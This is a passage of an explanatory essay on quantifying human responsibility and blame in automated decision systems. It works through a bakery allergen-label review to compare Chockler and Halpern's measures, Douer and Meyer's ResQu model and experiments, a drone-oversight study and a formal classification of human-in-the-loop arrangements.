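When either approval is enough, Marta's decision would matter only if Tom refused, and vice versa, so *k* is 1 for each of them. If ten reviewers all approved and any one approval was enough, each would have a responsibility of 1/10. A company could therefore reduce each reviewer's responsibility by adding reviewers whose approval is unnecessary. If it requires every reviewer's approval, each keeps a responsibility of 1, however many there are.

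These scores can add up to more than 1, so unlike the jury's percentages, they are not shares of a whole. They also do little to distinguish between people's responsibility when context is missing. In the reservoir case, the engineer's approval and the failure to enter the permit would each score 1, because both were necessary for the accident.

The scores can also change with how the analyst describes the events. Chockler and Halpern imagine Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's rock arriving first. If the description includes only who threw, each of them scores 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0 and Suzy scores either 1/2 or 1, depending on which hypothetical changes the analyst allows. If the bakery's system released the label as soon as Marta approved it, and Tom clicked a minute later, his score would similarly fall from 1/2 to 0.

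Chockler and Halpern suggest giving causes different weights when one contributes more than another. Their example is a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses when one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another leaves 100. They give each person a responsibility of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. Weights would make a difference if the porch could hold only 99 pounds, because either load alone would then break it. The weighted formula would assign 0.9 to the person who left 900 pounds and 0.1 to the other.

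The law often does not divide responsibility in this way. Chockler and Halpern cite an American legal principle that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury. If two rocks hit a $100 bottle at once, its owner may be able to recover the full $100 from whichever thrower has money.

### Blame and what the reviewer should have believed

The responsibility score leaves out what Marta knew. Chockler and Halpern deal with knowledge in a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility she would expect to have given her beliefs before she acted. It equals her average responsibility across the situations she considered possible, weighted by the probability she gave each one.

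Suppose Marta is the only reviewer and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the label is wrong. If it is wrong, her approval will have a responsibility of 1 for the harm. If it is right, there will be no harm to be responsible for. Her degree of blame is therefore:

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

But suppose the supplier's notice about the new seed mix was in a folder she was supposed to check. Anyone who read it would have put the chance of a wrong label at 60 per cent. Based on that evidence, her degree of blame is 0.6, though her action and its result are the same in both calculations.

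Chockler and Halpern use a firing squad to show how far blame and responsibility can differ. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have it, each has a degree of blame of 0.1. A marksman who fired the live bullet but was certain that his rifle held a blank would have a degree of blame of 0.

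That result would benefit a careless reviewer who never doubts the software. A court can avoid it by using the beliefs a person should have had. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor has no blame if he is judged by his actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that he should have known of the danger from the medical literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and his blame would be high if he were judged by that standard.

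The formula does not determine which set of beliefs to use, although the choice can matter more than the arithmetic. The dispute over what a commander should have known is about this choice. Chockler and Halpern note that under some legal theories, even a person's beliefs after the event are relevant. Using those beliefs would usually raise the doctor's score, since he now knows the patient has died, but it would judge him with hindsight.

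A low degree of blame does not necessarily excuse someone. A 2 per cent chance of printing the wrong weight on a loaf may be acceptable, while a 2 per cent chance of hiding an allergen probably isn't, even though both give a degree of blame of 0.02. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and accept that moral judgments need both. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they call responsibility.

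### How much a person adds to the machine's advice

A bakery designing its review process cannot use a formula that starts from a known accident. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) considers a measure of the same form, 1/(*N* + 1), and rejects it for this reason. Douer and Meyer wanted to measure the average contribution a person would make across many future cases, including those where the machine is only partly reliable.

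Their model uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. If an outcome *Z* can take several values *z*, each with probability *p*(*z*), its entropy is:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*z*)

Knowing the machine's output, *Y*, usually makes the final action less uncertain. Douer and Meyer write the uncertainty that remains as *H*(*Z*|*Y*) and attribute it to the person. For a system that classifies cases and leaves the decision to someone, they define that person's responsibility as:

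*responsibility* = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Suppose the bakery's software also checks finished labels, and recommends releasing half of them and holding the other half. Marta follows both kinds of advice equally often, so she also releases half the labels, and *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If she follows the advice 80 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is:

−0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 − 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72

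| How often Marta follows the advice | Her responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer also calculated what an ideal operator would contribute in a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not. They assumed the operator was rational, knew how reliable the machine was, and had some information of her own. In their main example, when the machine was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, her share fell below 20 per cent. When the machine was more than three times as good, her share was close to zero, even though she made the final decision on every attack.

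Her share was higher if she and the designers disagreed about how bad different mistakes were. A machine set to attack in uncertain cases is a poor guide for an operator who worries more about killing civilians, so she has to rely more on her own judgment. When the machine was three times as good as the operator, a large disagreement raised her share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

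In this model, it made no difference whether the operator had to authorise each attack or only had the power to stop it. But the calculation leaves out time, and an operator who has only two seconds to object is worse off than one whose silence stops the attack. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading, because people contribute much only when they have abilities or information the machine lacks.

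### The careless approver

One objection to the model is that it seems to reward carelessness. If Marta approves whatever the software recommends without reading the label, her responsibility under the model is 0. Yet most people would say that she is more to blame for a wrong label than a colleague who reads every label and sometimes disagrees with the software. If she tossed a coin instead of reading the software's advice, she would be just as careless, but her score would be 1 because her decisions would not depend on the software.

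The model measures only causal responsibility, which Douer and Meyer distinguish from role and moral responsibility. Marta's score of 0 means that her presence made no difference to which labels the bakery released, but it does not show whether she neglected her job or the job gave her no way to contribute.

Comparing her score with that of an ideal reviewer would help tell these apart. If an ideal reviewer with Marta's information would score 0.47 and she scores 0.05, she is probably giving the software too much weight. If the ideal reviewer would also score about 0.05, the bakery has given her a job with almost no influence, and it would be unfair to treat her approval as an important safeguard.

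The simple formula also works badly for AI agents that ask permission to act. The recommendation is always to go ahead, so it does not help predict the user's answer. A user who approves 97 per cent of requests would score 1, because the formula attributes all the variation in her answers to her. If she approved every request, her answers would not vary, and the formula would give 0 divided by 0. The full model also accounts for the information behind each recommendation, which could lower the score of someone whose refusals followed a predictable pattern.

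### Scoring a single decision

An average over many labels cannot show whether Marta acted well on the day she missed the sesame. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds measures for single past events. It opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always lose their jobs for disregarding a warning that turns out to be right, given how many warnings are false.

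One of their measures estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities she should reach using both the machine's information and her own with those she would reach using only one of the two. If she has nothing to add to the machine's information, her score is 0. A radiologist who has read about an old scar in the patient's notes scores higher if that fact changes the probabilities.

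Another measure scores how reasonable the action was, given the information the person had. It compares the expected value of her action, *U*(*chosen*), with that of the best available action, *U*(*best*):

*reasonableness* = *e*<sup>*U*(*chosen*) − *U*(*best*)</sup>

The best action scores 1, and worse actions score closer to 0. Suppose the bakery loses 5 units if it releases a wrong label and 1 unit if it holds a correct one. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the label is wrong, the expected loss is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 from releasing it and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 from holding it. Releasing it is better, so Marta's approval scores 1. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 3 from releasing it and 0.4 from holding it. Releasing it is now worse by 2.6, so her approval scores about 0.07.

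This partly answers the objection about careless approvers, because someone who approves a label she has good reason to doubt now gets a bad score. But the measure uses only the information Marta had when she decided. If she never opened the supplier's notice, her approval still scores 1. An investigator who thinks she should have read it has to repeat the calculation with the 60 per cent figure, as in Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame.

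The exact score also depends on the units. Doubling both costs would lower 0.07 to about 0.006, although the decision would be no worse relative to the alternative. The measure can therefore rank the options, but a court should not treat 0.07 as a percentage.

### What people contribute and what they think they contribute

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model's predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. In the first experiment, 60 students acted as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. They saw a rectangle on a screen and judged from its height whether an item was defective. Defective items were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square showed whether a classification system had classified the item as defective.

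The researchers made the two kinds of rectangle easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the rest. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 87 per cent of the time and another that was right 69 per cent. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. The table compares an ideal student's responsibility with the average the researchers measured.

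| Student's task | System | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap was among students who had the hard task and the accurate system. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better on average by following every recommendation, so a high responsibility score can be a sign of poor judgment. Their behavior resembles the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists.

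In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two versions of the accurate system. One matched the students' priorities, while the other almost never missed a defective item but also flagged 65 per cent of the good ones. The students' predicted share of responsibility was 12 per cent with the first version and 73 per cent with the second, and the measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent. A company that protects itself by making its software flag every faint shadow on a scan would similarly leave more of the decision to the radiologist.

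Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages across the six conditions, so the model was good at predicting which conditions would lead people to contribute more. It was less good at predicting how much they would contribute, as the gap between 12 and 46 per cent shows.

The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the hard task rated their contribution 2.5 with the accurate system and 4.3 with the less accurate one. Their opinion of the system influenced these ratings more than their actual contribution did. The questions were about how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it, so the ratings do not show whether they would have accepted blame for a mistake.

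A separate question, closer to blame, was whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Students agreed less when the system was more accurate, but no group's average in either experiment fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale. They seem to have thought that a person could contribute little and still be responsible, which fits the distinction between causal and role responsibility.

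The task was simple, the students got immediate feedback, and nobody could be hurt. Most were engineering students, who may think about machines differently from nurses or soldiers.

### Feeling responsible for a drone crash

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked about moral responsibility more directly in *Don't blame me*. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble, for example in bad weather. After each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always displayed six actions. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or only one, and a simulated AI blocked the rest as unsafe.

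In the first nine videos, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those in the other three groups. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly. The paper's summary reports the same for ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

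Participants with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine videos, because the AI had already chosen correctly for them. Reducing the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, restricting the options made the drone safer only when people had no real choice. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

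Participants with one option could refuse it, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call such a refusal a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. An employee who can only approve a recommendation or leave an urgent problem unsolved is in a similar position.

No choice in the experiment could have prevented the final crash, yet people who had several options felt more responsible than those who had one. This suggests that a company could abuse its employees' sense of responsibility by adding a few useless options to an approval screen, making them feel responsible for results they cannot change. The experiment was a simulation with people who were not trained drone supervisors, so it is weak evidence of how professionals would feel after a real accident. It also measured only how responsible people felt, which is a poor guide to how responsible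 they were.

### Three ways to put a person in the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies the arrangement between person and program instead of scoring the person. It borrows from the theory of computation the *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. Here, the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers could lead the program to different results. The person can also stop the program, but stopping it does not count as a different result.

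This gives three arrangements, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner:

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Only let the program finish or stop it | It proposes one route, and the driver takes it or not |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which settles the result | It offers the fastest, cheapest and most reliable routes, and the driver chooses |
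| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance | It asks when and why the driver is travelling, and may suggest the train |

Marta's review of the allergen label is trivial monitoring, because she can only approve the label or stop it. Chockler and Halpern's formula still gives her a responsibility of 1, since stopping the label would have prevented the harm. "Trivial" describes her influence on what the software produces. Her ability to stop a dangerous result may still be an important safeguard.

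Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential to make a system reliable, because the person has more chances to notice a problem and to bring in her own knowledge and values. They argue that UK and EU law takes too little account of the differences between these arrangements, and should assign responsibility without scapegoating people who could not have prevented a failure.

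They also claim that a trade-off between responsibility and explainability is unavoidable, because each additional question creates more paths the program might take and makes the result harder to predict. They treat predicting what a program will do as equivalent to explaining what it has done, which seems wrong. Nobody can predict a long conversation between a doctor and a diagnostic program, but an investigator can read the transcript afterwards and see which answer changed the diagnosis. A good record could therefore make a long exchange easier to explain than a single click on "approve".

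More questions help only if they are about the right facts. The bakery's software could ask Marta ten questions about the label's layout without the sesame coming up. One question about whether a supplier had changed an ingredient would have given her a reason to open the folder.
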